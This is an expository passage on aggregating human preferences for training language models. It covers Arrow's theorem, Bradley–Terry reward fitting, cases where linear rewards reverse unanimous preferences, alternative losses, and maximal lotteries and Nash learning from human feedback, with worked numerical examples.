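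Evidence from real preferences is more reassuring, though none of it measures exactly what we need. Cycles are rare in large elections, although Liu and colleagues cite a real example from a 2001 study by Peter Kurrild-Klitgaard. Of Boehmer and Schaar's elections, 86 percent had a Condorcet winner, but these could still have had cycles among the other candidates, and most of the "voters" weren't people. The errors that Dong and colleagues found in joke ratings and sushi rankings can occur without a majority cycle, because there may be no reward that fits the sizes of the majorities even when one fits their directions.

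The cycles that Gordienko and colleagues found in 51 of 57 academic subjects are weak evidence about people, because the raters were metrics such as accuracy and speed, which often conflict. To measure how often people's judgments of chatbot responses form cycles, a developer would need several people to compare all the pairs among the same responses, but developers normally collect one label per pair.

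Even if cycles are rare, that would help only a training method that follows majorities. The standard fit follows Borda scores, which can violate IIA when there is no cycle.

### Averaging how strongly people feel

In Arrow's theorem, raters submit only rankings. If a developer knew how much each response was worth to each person, it could rank the responses by their average value. This ranking would be transitive and respect unanimity, and the order of any two responses would depend only on their own values. The economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for this approach in 1955. He proved that a group's values must be a weighted sum of its members' values if every member and the group choose consistently among gambles, and the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are.

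Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, reach a similar conclusion for RLHF. They assume that each type of user has its own reward function and compares responses according to the Bradley–Terry model. These comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so adding a constant to all of one type's rewards doesn't change the data. A method of combining the rewards should therefore give the same ranking whatever the constants are. They prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums, with or without an added constant, meet this requirement.

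Maximizing the reward of the worst-off person doesn't pass. Suppose response x is worth 3 to one person and 1 to another, while y is worth 2 to both. The lowest reward is 1 for x and 2 for y, so y wins. Adding 5 to all of the second person's rewards wouldn't change how either person answers any comparison, but the lowest reward would then be 3 for x and still 2 for y, so x would win.

Averaging rewards is also a problem because it requires a common scale. In the Bradley–Terry model, the size of a preference depends on how consistently a rater chooses. A rater who picks x over y 73 percent of the time has a reward difference of 1, and one who always picks x has an infinite difference. Averaging these rewards therefore gives decisive raters more influence than careless ones, even if just as much is at stake for both.

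### Why pooled comparisons don't reveal the average

Accepting that scale doesn't make average values recoverable from pooled comparisons. Halpern and colleagues point out that the problem remains even with only two responses, as these numbers show:

| Group | Chooses x over y | Reward of x minus reward of y |
|---|---|---|
| 60% of raters | 80% of the time | 1.39 |
| 40% of raters | 5% of the time | −2.94 |

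Together, the raters choose x half the time (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5). But y's average reward is 0.35 higher, because the minority has much stronger preferences. If x and y traded places in the table, the comparisons would still split 50–50, but x would have the higher average. The average probability of choosing x would determine the average difference in reward only if each rater's probability rose linearly with that rater's difference in reward.

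A 50–50 split could also come from raters who have no preference but had to pick one response. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) studies when pairwise data can distinguish lasting differences between people from judgments that a forced choice hides.

The standard fit doesn't maximize the average reward, and it can favor responses that few people like much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users value a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. Another third swap the values of the long and short summaries. The rest value the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The long and short summaries both average 1.33, and the medium one averages 1. But the medium summary wins slightly more than half of its comparisons with each of the others, so it gets the highest fitted reward.

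They found a similar gap using a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They treated the four answers as options and estimated each answer's reward for Republicans, Democrats and everyone else. Borda's rule ranked the third answer highest, although it was no group's favorite. The average reward ranked the fourth, "not at all likely", highest. A modest change in how often each answer appeared in comparisons also changed Borda's winner. Because the rewards came from an assumed model of how people choose, this is evidence that the two rules can differ on realistic data, but not evidence of how strongly anyone felt.

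### What a second comparison adds

Developers could learn more by recording which comparisons came from the same person. Suppose each rater in the table judges x and y twice, independently. If everyone were indifferent, 25 percent would choose x both times. In the table's population 38.5 percent would, so the developer can tell that the raters disagree. But the figure is also 38.5 percent if x and y are swapped, so the developer still can't tell which has the higher average. A third judgment would help, because 30.7 percent of raters would choose x all three times in the table's population and 34.8 percent would in the swapped one.

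Shirali and colleagues use pairs of labels from the same person to correct the standard training objective. The correction is approximate, as we would expect from this example. They also show that a method can learn the best policy for the average reward if every type of user gives feedback on every comparison. However, their method for doing this learns only from comparisons on which all types agree. They prove that no method that tunes the language model directly on comparisons can also use those on which types disagree and still be sure of finding that policy.

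Stronger assumptions make the problem easier. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes each response by a list of features. Each rater gives every feature a positive or negative weight, and a response's value to that rater is the weighted sum of its features. If the developer can ask about feature differences in any direction, one comparison per rater is enough to find the response with the highest average value.

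Suppose a rater answers many questions about randomly chosen differences between responses. The differences the rater favors point, on average, in the direction of that rater's weights. Asking many raters one question each reveals the population's average weights in the same way. Getting the right information is harder than using it to maximize average value. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, in a linear model of this kind, this maximization is a linear optimization problem, which computers can solve efficiently.

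This result is consistent with the two-response example because Ge and colleagues assume that every rater's list of weights has the same geometric length, which fixes how one person's strength of feeling compares with another's. Some such assumption is needed because a rater who cared twice as much about everything would give exactly the same answers.

One comparison per rater also can't show how unequally people benefit. Suppose half of one population wants long responses and half wants short ones, while another population is divided in the same way between formal and casual responses. Every question splits both populations 50–50. Two questions per person can tell the populations apart if the longer response is slightly more formal in one question and slightly less formal in the other. People who care about length will choose the longer response both times or the shorter one both times,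 while people who care about formality will choose the longer response once and the shorter one once.

Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per rater are enough to identify the whole distribution of weights in their model. A single question about whether a preference is strong also works, for almost any definition of "strong". A developer who knows this distribution could choose a goal other than the highest average. For example, suppose one response is worth 2 to everyone, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. Both average 2, but multiplying people's values together favors the first.

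Comparisons can therefore provide some of the information that Arrow's framework leaves out. But Ge and colleagues note that developers typically discard the identifiers that show which answers came from the same person.

### When developers see only a sample

Qiu (2024), in *Representative Social Choice*, extends Arrow's result to rules that see only part of a population's preferences. The population has opinions on many issues, each with the same number of possible outcomes. The rule receives a random sample in which each entry is one person's ranking of the outcomes on one issue. It must then rank the outcomes on every issue. Because any sample can be misleading, Qiu requires each condition to hold only with a probability that approaches 1 quickly as the sample grows:

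- Unanimity: if the whole population prefers x to y, the rule ranks x above y.
- Independence: if the same share of two populations prefers x to y, and the populations differ only on that issue, the rule orders x and y the same way for both.
- Convergence: unless the population is evenly split between x and y, the rule settles on one order.

No rule meets all three conditions when issues have three or more outcomes and every combination of results is allowed. More data can therefore remove sampling error but not the conflict between Arrow's conditions. Qiu doesn't need to rule out dictators separately, because the sample is anonymous. The convergence condition excludes rules that stay random however large the sample is, such as copying one randomly chosen person. A stronger version of the theorem also covers cases where some combinations are not allowed.

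Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to issues with only two outcomes, since there are no irrelevant alternatives. On such issues, majority voting comes close to the best possible result if the sample is large enough. Qiu counts the preference labels used to train language models as two-outcome issues.

But this doesn't exempt a reward model from Arrow's theorem. If every pair of responses is a separate issue, a reward can represent the answers only if they form a ranking. Qiu's version of majority voting handles such restrictions by choosing the allowed result that agrees with the most sampled judgments. When the allowed results are rankings and every pair is equally likely to be sampled, this is Kemeny's rule applied to the sample, and Kemeny's rule violates IIA.

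Qiu's bound on the sample size is more encouraging. It depends on the VC dimension, which is the largest number of judgments that some allowed result would always match, whichever way each judgment went. For rankings of m responses, the VC dimension is m − 1, so the number of judgments needed grows only a little faster than m, even though the number of pairs grows with m².

All of this assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people whose preferences should count. Mishra reports that about half of OpenAI's raters were Filipino or Bangladeshi nationals. No aggregation rule can account for opinions missing from the sample.

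### Written principles and AI graders

The leading developers don't publish how much of their feedback comes from AI systems, so it is unclear how far training still depends on pooled human comparisons. But replacing human raters doesn't necessarily avoid the aggregation problem. In constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model judges responses against a written list of principles. Halpern and colleagues observe that this moves the problem to the list. People with different values have to agree on it, and something still has to resolve conflicts between its principles.

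Rankings by different principles can form a cycle, just as rankings by different people can. Gordienko and colleagues compared three models on formal logic questions. From best to worst, the order was GPT-4, Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5 on accuracy; Qwen1.5, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 on speed; and GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Qwen1.5 on brevity. GPT-4 therefore beats Qwen1.5 on two of the three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Three principles for judging a chatbot's responses could conflict in the same way.

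However, Arrow's conditions are less compelling for principles than for people. If a developer decides that safety always comes first, safety is a dictator in Arrow's sense whenever the safety ranking has no ties, but few people would call that unfair to the other principles. A grader can also consider how seriously a response violates each principle, which a ranking leaves out. The grader then needs a way to compare a serious breach of honesty with a minor breach of safety, much as averaging people's values requires a common scale.

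Using a single AI grader may not avoid the need for aggregation. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether each of seven open-weight models makes choices that fit one underlying ranking. They asked the models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes, repeating each comparison many times while varying the wording, the order of the options and the labels.

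If noise around one ranking explained a model's choices, they should satisfy a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Whenever the model chooses x over y and y over z, each at least half the time, it should choose x over z at least as often as the more frequent of those two choices. In nearly all combinations of model and task, violations of this condition were too large for this kind of noise to explain. They remained when the researchers held the wording and order fixed.

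A model can violate the condition without its choices forming a cycle. If it chooses x over y 70 percent of the time, y over z 70 percent and x over z 60 percent, it breaks the condition, but its majority choices are transitive. Some of the violations were cycles. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete.

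Chawla and colleagues suggest that each language model mixes several consistent rankings, which it may have learned from writers and raters with different values. A statistical model with several rankings often predicted the language models' choices better than one with a single ranking, and the estimated number of rankings ranged from one to almost five. But some of the highest estimates were for factual questions. OLMo 3 7B, for instance, appeared to use nearly five rankings of American cities by population. Different values can't explain those, so gaps in knowledge may explain part of the pattern in the moral dilemmas too.

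If the explanation is right, an AI grader's verdict is a weighted vote among rankings, with weights that nobody chose. Even if the explanation is wrong, the cycles mean that fitting a reward to one grader's choices can involve the same conflict as fitting one to many people's choices.

### How much of the conflict is unavoidable

Arrow's theorem applies to a method that learns one reward from rankings and has to work for every possible group of raters, but it doesn't imply that the method will serve any particular group badly. Dai and Fleisig reject the "naive interpretation" that impossibility results make direct public input untenable, because the conditions worth insisting on depend on the decision.

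A training method can also create conflicts that the theorem doesn't require. Because the eleven raters' majorities form a cycle, any reward that ranks A, B and C must contradict at least one of those majorities, but the Bradley–Terry fit contradicts two. A Bradley–Terry fit can even rank another option above a majority's first choice when there is no cycle.

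## Why can a trained reward contradict raters who all agree?

Arrow's theorem implies that every rule breaks some condition, but that condition doesn't have to be unanimity. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all put x above y when every rater prefers x. So does a Bradley–Terry fit that can give each response any reward, because it ranks responses by Borda score. Real reward models, however, compute every reward from one shared set of parameters, so raising the reward of one response also changes the rewards of others. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that this restriction can make the best-fitting reward reverse a preference that all the raters share.

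### Rewards built from features

The paper's model, which it calls linear social choice, treats responses and raters in the same way as the work on asking each rater only one or two questions. The learned reward is also a weighted sum of a response's features:

r(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The features are fixed, and training chooses only the weights. One way to build such a reward model is to replace the last layer of a pretrained language model with a new one that turns the model's internal representation into a single number, and to train only that layer. Assuming that each rater also ranks responses by a weighted sum of these features favors the linear reward, because it could then reproduce any single rater's ranking exactly.

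Training minimizes a total loss, which includes a term ℓ(r(y) − r(x)) for each time a rater prefers x to y. In the Bradley–Terry model, ℓ(t) is log(1 + e^t). The theorem covers any ℓ that takes a value below ℓ(0) somewhere and is either strictly convex or both convex and never decreasing, where convex means that the slope never falls as t rises. The Bradley–Terry loss and most common alternatives meet these conditions. For every such ℓ, there are responses and raters for which the linear reward with the lowest total loss reverses a unanimous preference. That reward can also fail to return the majority ranking even when the majorities contain no cycle and a linear reward could reproduce their order.

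The theorem holds even when every rater supplies a complete ranking, so collecting more comparisons from the same people would not remove the problem.

### Eleven raters who all like clarity

Suppose eleven raters compare four responses, each described by two features, length and clarity. All eleven like clarity. Nine also like length and value a response at clarity plus length, while the other two dislike length and value it at clarity minus length. One of the responses, Q′, is a slightly clearer version of another, Q.

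| Response | Length | Clarity | Value to the nine | Value to the two | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 2.33 |
| Q′ | 2 | 1.1 | 3.1 | −0.9 | 1.33 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | 3 | −1 | 1.38 |
| R | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All eleven raters prefer Q′ to Q. But if they compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives length a weight of 0.95 and clarity a weight of −0.52, so Q gets the higher reward. Nine of the raters rank the responses P>Q′>Q>R. A linear reward with equal positive weights would reproduce that ranking, but the fit produces P>Q>Q′>R. With unrestricted rewards, Q′ would get a much higher reward than Q, because its Borda score is 22 and Q's is 11.

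The negative weight on clarity comes from the pairs on which raters disagree. Raters split 9 to 2 on each of these pairs, so the loss is lower when the reward gap between P and Q is similar to the gap between Q and R. Q is 2 points longer than R, while P is only 1 point longer than Q, so if only length counted, the gap between Q and R would be twice the gap between P and Q. Q is also clearer than R, so penalizing clarity makes the two gaps more equal.

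The unanimous pair pushes the weight on clarity up only weakly, because Q′ is just 0.1 points clearer than Q. Even a clarity weight of 1 would raise the predicted share of raters who prefer Q′ from 50 percent to only about 52. The fit would order the two correctly if Q′ were more than about 0.26 points clearer, or if the raters compared Q′ with Q at least three times as often as the other pairs. Halpern and colleagues similarly explain that a trained reward can contradict a unanimous comparison when other comparisons are more frequent or involve larger differences in features.

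The mistake about Q′ and Q is small, but the weights apply to every response. If a new response is 2 points clearer than another of the same length, its reward is about 1 point lower, although all eleven raters would prefer it. Reinforcement learning on this reward would push a language model toward long, unclear answers.

The example depends on the raters disagreeing about some pairs. If they agreed on every pair, the developer could multiply their shared weights by a large number and bring the whole loss close to zero. When they disagree about a pair, a large reward gap on it incurs a large loss from the minority's votes, which limits how large the weights can be. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this limit to a budget, which the fit uses on the comparisons that reduce the loss most. The paper also shows that an explicit cap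 on the weights can cause the same failure with only one rater.

### Filling the ranking in Copeland order

One possible fix is to train on the majority's choice for each pair. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that, for standard losses, this returns the majority ranking whenever one exists and a linear reward can produce it. In the example, it would return P>Q′>Q>R.

But this method can break unanimity, and so can every other linear rule that uses only the directions of the majorities. The proof uses nine responses with four features each. Eight of the responses have a value of 1 or −1 on one feature and 0 on the others. The ninth, Z, has a value of 0.2 on all four. Z's reward is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is always smaller than the largest weight, ignoring signs. One of the other eight responses has a reward equal to that largest weight, so Z can never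 come first, even if it wins every pairwise comparison.

The paper then fixes a majority graph in which Z does win every comparison. Whichever response a rule ranks above Z, five raters who all prefer Z to that response could have produced the same graph. A rule that uses only the graph would give the same ranking for those raters, so it must sometimes contradict all five.

Kemeny's rule can also contradict unanimous raters if it may choose only among rankings that a linear reward can produce. This restricted rule still satisfies reinforcement for whole rankings. Requiring it to respect unanimous pairs restores unanimity, but the rule then no longer satisfies reinforcement.

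The paper's own solution is called leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality. It builds the ranking from the top:

1. List every pair on which all raters agree. The final ranking must keep these pairs in order.
2. Take the response with the highest Copeland score and check whether any weights can put it first without breaking step 1. If not, try the response with the next highest score, and so on.
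3. Fill second place in the same way, keeping first place fixed, and continue to the bottom.

The resulting rule ranks one response above another whenever every rater does, and it returns the majority ranking whenever a linear reward can produce it. If more than half the raters put the same response first, the rule does too. Moving the winning response up a rater's list can't make it lose.

Each check is a linear program, and a thousand responses could require about half a million checks. The method uses only the unanimous pairs and the direction of each majority, so it doesn't need complete rankings. But it needs at least one set of weights that respects every unanimous pair. The paper guarantees this by assuming that each rater's ranking comes from a linear reward.

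The guarantee also covers only pairs on which all raters agree, so a pair loses it if one rater in a thousand clicks the wrong button. The rule also chooses a ranking, while training a language model requires rewards. Many different weights can produce the same ranking, and they may order new responses differently. They also give different reward gaps, which affect how strongly reinforcement learning favors one response over another.

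### Larger models

A reward more flexible than the linear model can also violate unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that this can happen when the reward is a polynomial in the features, whatever limit the developer sets on its degree.

Their proof uses two features and three raters. Two raters care only about getting more of the first feature, x, and the third cares only about getting more of the second, y. Most of the responses lie along lines on which x rises while y falls twice as fast. A reward of −x − y increases along these lines, so it agrees with the majority that wants more x. Hollender and Kraiczy place enough responses on these lines that no other polynomial fits as well. They then add a response with slightly more of both features than an existing one. All three raters prefer the new response, but it gets a lower reward.

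This construction needs more responses as the degree of the polynomial grows, from 8 for degree 2 to 112 for degree 10. A similar proof covers small neural networks with one hidden layer, if their parameters stay within a suitable bound. It uses 27 responses for a network with two hidden units and about 1.5 million for one with a hundred, although a construction with fewer responses may exist.

These results show that for each model size, some dataset causes a failure. But if the responses are fixed, a model flexible enough to give each of them any reward fixes the failure, because its fit follows the Borda scores again and respects unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that their result extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the kind of network behind language models, but have not proved it.

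### Changing the comparisons

The other option is to keep the linear reward and change the data. In a linear model, a rater's choice between two responses depends only on the difference between the responses' features. This difference has a direction, such as "longer but less clear", and a size. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that a linear fit respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions equally, all the differences have the same size, and at least two raters have weights that point in different directions. This holds for every pair in the feature space, including those that nobody has compared.

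The proof relies on the symmetry of such evenly spread data, which makes each rater's loss depend only on the size of the fitted weights and the angle between them and that rater's own weights. Suppose all raters like some direction but the fitted reward gives it no positive weight. Tilting the fitted weights toward that direction, without changing their size, brings them closer to every rater's weights. This reduces every rater's loss, so the original weights were not the best fit.

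A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling each difference in features before calculating the loss. In the four-response example, this alone puts Q′ above Q, because their small difference then counts as much as any other. In general, both conditions matter. Hollender and Kraiczy give a case in which the comparisons cover all directions equally but unanimity fails because the lengths differ.

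Covering all directions is harder, because language models represent responses with hundreds or thousands of features, and the responses they generate differ much more in some directions than in others. The theorem assumes perfectly even coverage, and Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would come close enough to that.

A reward trained on perfectly even data still may not follow the majority, and Hollender and Kraiczy question whether it should. With two camps, following every majority would mean using only one camp's weights when it makes up 51 percent, then switching entirely to the other's when it falls to 49 percent. A developer might reasonably prefer a compromise that shifts gradually as the camps change in size.

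### Small departures from a linear reward

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add a separate adjustment to each response's linear reward and look for the smallest total adjustment that makes the ranking respect every unanimous pair. The ranking also follows the majorities, except for some that the method drops to break cycles. The method needs only one linear program, which has a solution even when no linear reward can respect the unanimous pairs, because the adjustments alone could produce any ranking.

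A small total adjustment is not enough to show that preferences are nearly linear. The method requires the preferred response in each pair to lead by at least a chosen margin, and with m responses, the smallest total adjustment is never more than about m²/4 times that margin. A developer can therefore make the total as small as desired by choosing a small enough margin.

The adjustments also don't help with new responses, because each applies to only one response in the data. A second version of the method therefore penalizes the linear part for the pairs it gets wrong, and the developer then uses only the linear part.

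Nasipuri and colleagues tested this version on data that Google DeepMind collected for a project on AI-assisted deliberation. Groups of five people had each ranked four AI-written statements on a topic. The researchers sampled 500 of these groups' rankings and represented each statement with 768 features from a pretrained model, which they did not train further. They also repeated the test with fewer features. The table gives the percentage of pairs that each reward put in the wrong order:

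| Features | Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | Bradley–Terry | 17.5 | 2.2 | 22.7 |
| 768 | New method | 1.4 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
| 500 | Bradley–Terry | 20.5 | 3.3 | 26.4 |
| 500 | New method | 13.3 | 5.1 | 16.1 |
| 150 | Bradley–Terry | 25.7 | 8.3 | 31.4 |
| 150 | New method | 23.5 | 9.3 | 28.2 |

The 16.12 percent reduction reported in the paper is a drop of 16.12 percentage points, from 17.51 to 1.39 percent, so the new method removed about 92 percent of the errors. It also removed about four fifths of the errors on unanimous pairs. Both methods used linear rewards and the same features, so most of those errors were avoidable.

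There are several reasons to expect a smaller improvement in practice. The new method is fitted directly to get these pairs right, while Bradley–Terry is fitted to predict how the votes split. The researchers also capped the Bradley–Terry weights and stopped fitting after at most 100 steps. Most importantly, they describe no test on statements left out of the fitting. Ordering 500 sets of four statements requires putting 1,500 neighboring pairs in the right order. By a standard rule of thumb, 768 weights can satisfy about twice as many arbitrary requirements as there are weights, or roughly 1,500, so the method might have fitted random rankings almost as well. With 150 features, the new method's overall advantage shrinks to about two percentage points, and Bradley–Terry makes fewer errors on unanimous pairs.

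### More features reveal more cycles

Adding features makes it easier to respect unanimity, but it doesn't resolve conflicts between majorities. Dong and colleagues separate these effects by comparing a reward model's loss with the loss of a model that predicts every vote share exactly. They prove that the excess loss has two parts. The first, the embedding loss, arises because the features treat different responses as the same. The second, the agreement cost, remains because no single reward can match the vote shares that the features still distinguish.

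The original eleven raters, whose majorities form a cycle from A to B to C and back to A, are an example. If the features can distinguish all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, and the whole excess of about 0.061 per comparison is agreement cost. If the features can't distinguish A from B, both must get the same reward. That leaves only two distinguishable options, so there is no cycle and no agreement cost, but the embedding loss is about 0.062, which means the richer features barely improve the fit.

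In Dong and colleagues' experiments, the agreement cost grew as reward models made finer distinctions between responses, while the embedding loss fell. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate number of feature dimensions. This minimum probably reflects imperfect fitting, because a reward that uses more features can always match one that uses fewer, so its best possible fit to the same comparisons can't be worse.

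### When training also changes the features

Halpern and colleagues call the linear model a convenient special case, since developers often train the features together with the final layer. Training can then correct a mistake by changing the features as well as the weights. In the example with length and clarity, it could create a new feature that separates Q′ from Q, and so rank them correctly without changing the weight on clarity.

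Training the features doesn't guarantee that the reward will agree with unanimous raters. The last layer usually still computes a weighted sum, so the linear theorem applies to the learned features. But its counterexamples depend on responses having particular positions in feature space, and training tends to move responses away from positions that cause a high loss. A large model that fits its training data closely should therefore reverse few unanimous preferences within those data.

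New responses are a greater concern, because a model could learn to rank Q′ above Q as a special case and still penalize clarity elsewhere. Neither the Borda theorem nor leximax Copeland rules this out, because both cover only the responses in the data. The result on evenly spread comparisons covers new responses, but only for linear rewards on fixed features. When training changes the features, it also changes the directions and lengths of the differences between responses, so data that were evenly spread at the start may become uneven.

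Dong and colleagues also studied features and rewards that change together over repeated rounds, with the language model shifting toward high-reward responses after each round. They found no guarantee that the errors caused by coarse features or the frequency of cycles would fall. The process could settle only when all remaining responses had the same reward. However, their update has no penalty for moving away from the original model, so this result is weak evidence about a single round of training on a fixed dataset.

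How much the failure matters also depends on who or what does the ranking. Thousands of people rarely agree completely, and developers who collect one label per pair couldn't detect it if they did. Hollender and Kraiczy think unanimity is more relevant when a few written principles replace the raters. If one response is more helpful, more honest and less harmful than another, a reward that scores it lower is hard to defend.

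None of these papers tests a large reward model whose features were trained on the comparisons. The theorems are strong evidence that minimizing a standard loss doesn't guarantee a reward that agrees with unanimous raters, but they don't show how often the reward contradicts them. The best estimate here comes from the deliberation data, where the Bradley–Terry reward reversed 2.2 percent of unanimous pairs, but that test used fixed features and groups of only five people. A developer could measure the rate directly by setting aside pairs on which several raters or principles all agree, then counting how many the trained reward puts in the wrong order.

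## What can be done instead of learning one Borda-like score?

The smallest change a developer can make to move away from Borda's rule is to keep a single reward but fit it with a different loss.

### A different loss for the same reward

In a Bradley–Terry fit, each rater who prefers x to y adds log(1 + e^(−d)) to the loss, where d is r(x) − r(y). This term keeps growing as the reward puts y further above x, so the fit makes concessions to raters whom it strongly contradicts. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, propose two replacements, modeled on Kemeny's and Copeland's rules. Their smoothed Kemeny loss for the same judgment is

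σ(−d/τ)

This is close to 0 if x's reward is well above y's, and close to 1 if it is well below. The number τ sets how large the gap has to be. As τ shrinks, each judgment that the rewards contradict adds 1 to the total and the others add 0, so the total becomes Kemeny's count of disagreements. An and colleagues prove that the best-fitting rewards then give a Kemeny ranking or, if the reward model can't produce one, the best ranking it can produce.

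If every response can have any reward, the loss exactly equals the expected number of disagreements between the raters and a random ranking drawn from the Luce model, with e^(r(x)/τ) as the weight of x, even when τ is not small. An average can't be lower than the smallest value it averages, so no rewards can bring the total for the eleven raters below Kemeny's 12. The total approaches 12 as the gaps between rewards widen in the order A>B>C.

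Training may not reach that order. If it starts with equal rewards and takes small steps, the rewards first spread out in Borda's order, B>A>C, and A overtakes B only later. If it starts with B far above C and C far above A, small steps widen those gaps and training settles on B>C>A, which has 14 disagreements. Finding Kemeny's ranking is NP-hard, so a smooth version of the objective is unlikely to make the problem easy.

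The sizes of the gaps between scores are another problem. A Bradley–Terry gap reflects how the vote split, but under the smoothed Kemeny loss, wider gaps in the right order always lower the loss, so their size depends largely on when training stops. Reinforcement learning then magnifies those gaps.

The smoothed Copeland loss for a judgment that x is better than y is

−s(d) + (λ/2) × d², where s(d) = tanh(k × (σ(d/τ) − 1/2))

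For large k, s(d) jumps from about −1 to about 1 as d passes zero, so it depends on little more than which response is ahead. The term with λ keeps the rewards finite. An and colleagues prove that, for a single pair, this loss favors the majority's choice. The Bradley–Terry loss does too, but the full ranking depends on the sum over all pairs. When s is sharp, that sum is the number of contradicted judgments minus the number of respected ones, which is Kemeny's objective again. When λ is large, the rewards stay near zero, where s is almost a straight line, so they follow the Borda scores. Neither version gives Copeland's three-way tie for the eleven raters.

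The paper proves that a score built from s approaches a count of wins minus losses, but these are wins under the model's own rewards, not the raters' majorities. A developer who wants Copeland's ranking can get it more simply by fitting a Bradley–Terry reward to majority labels.

An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine options. Each option had its own reward, and no language model was involved. The smoothed Kemeny loss consistently came closer to Kemeny's ranking than the Bradley–Terry loss did. When the comparisons came from a mixture of hidden contexts, it always put a Condorcet winner first, while Bradley–Terry often didn't. The smoothed Copeland loss found Copeland's winner when the majorities were stable but was less reliable near ties. (Copeland's and Kemeny's rules agree when there is no cycle, so success in those cases can't show which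 of them the loss follows.)

Bradley–Terry also stayed far from Kemeny's ranking when a single set of utilities generated the preferences, which is hard to attribute to the voting rules. If the probability of preferring one option to another depended only on the gap between their utilities, all three rules would give the same order, so incomplete training or sampling noise may partly explain the result.

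A new loss is still subject to Arrow's theorem, and it doesn't by itself protect unanimous preferences as leximax Copeland does. Training a network to imitate a voting rule has a similar weakness. An and Du describe a study by Hornischer and Terzopoulou in which networks accurately predicted a rule's winners but still violated the conditions that define the rule. Training directly on those conditions worked better, but it produced new rules that could differ substantially from any named rule.

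### Maximal lotteries

The next step is to stop asking for a ranking. Imagine a game in which two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The winner receives the majority margin between the two responses. On the eleven-rater profile, a player who always chooses A loses 1 to an opponent who chooses C. A player who always chooses B loses 3 to A, and one who always chooses C loses 7 to B. The only safe strategy is to choose at random, with probabilities that leave the opponent nothing to exploit:

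- Against A, the gain from C must equal the loss from B: P(C) × 1 = P(B) × 3.
- Against B, the gain from A must equal the loss from C: P(A) × 3 = P(C) × 7.
- Against C, the gain from B must equal the loss from A: P(B) × 7 = P(A) × 1.

The solution is 7/11 for A, 1/11 for B and 3/11 for C. This is the profile's maximal lottery, a probability distribution over options that no other distribution beats in expected majority margin.

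The lottery gives Borda's winner, B, the smallest probability. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) derives a formula for an option's probability when three camps form a cycle like this one, which amounts to 1 minus twice the share of raters who rank the option second. Five of the eleven raters put B second, so its probability is 1/11. In this cycle, the lottery penalizes an option for being many people's second choice, which Borda's rule rewards.

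If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always chooses it. Liu and colleagues prove that, when no pair is tied, the lottery picks at random among at least three options whenever there is no Condorcet winner. They present this as a way to preserve minority preferences, but it does so only by accident, because the lottery spreads its probability when majorities conflict with each other, not whenever a minority disagrees. If 51 percent of raters prefer X to Y and there are no other options, the lottery chooses X every time.

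### Which of Arrow's conditions the lottery drops

Maximal lotteries don't require a transitive ranking. The group can still compare any two distributions by their expected margin. This comparison depends only on the votes between options that appear in them, so a form of independence of irrelevant alternatives still holds. The comparisons can form a cycle, but von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some distribution is never beaten, which is all the rule needs. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite a 2020 proof by Brandl and Brandt that maximal lotteries are the only rule that satisfies Arrow's conditions when they are suitably restated for lotteries.

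The restatement matters because the probabilities can still depend on other options. If the four B>C>A raters switch to B>A>C, no one's preference between A and B changes, yet B's probability falls from 1/11 to zero because A is now the Condorcet winner. The rule does guarantee that deleting an option with zero probability leaves the lottery unchanged, assuming there is only one maximal lottery.

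Choosing by lottery also removes two conflicts that affect Condorcet-consistent rules with a single winner. If two groups of raters have the same maximal lottery, it is also a maximal lottery for the combined group, because the combined group's majority margins are the sums of the two groups' margins. Maura-Rivero and colleagues report that maximal lotteries also satisfy a version of participation. Linear programming can compute a maximal lottery quickly from a table of margins.

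### Nash learning from human feedback

A language model has too many possible responses for such a table, so developers have to approximate the lottery by training. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced a method for this in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). In place of a reward model, they train a preference model, which takes two responses and estimates the probability that a rater prefers the first. Because it scores pairs, it can represent a cycle. The language model then learns to produce responses that the preference model favors over those of an opponent, which is usually some version of the language model itself. The goal is

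the largest possible value, over policies π, of the smallest P(π over π′), over opponents π′

where a policy is a way of distributing probability over responses. In practice, developers add a penalty that keeps both players close to the starting model. Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that without this penalty the solution is a maximal lottery, provided that raters who are indifferent choose at random.

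The DeepMind researchers tried several versions on a text-summarization task. The versions trained against an opponent that mixed the current model with the starting one did best in pairwise comparisons, and they also beat a model trained by RLHF. The researchers said they aimed to illustrate the method, not to establish which approach is superior.

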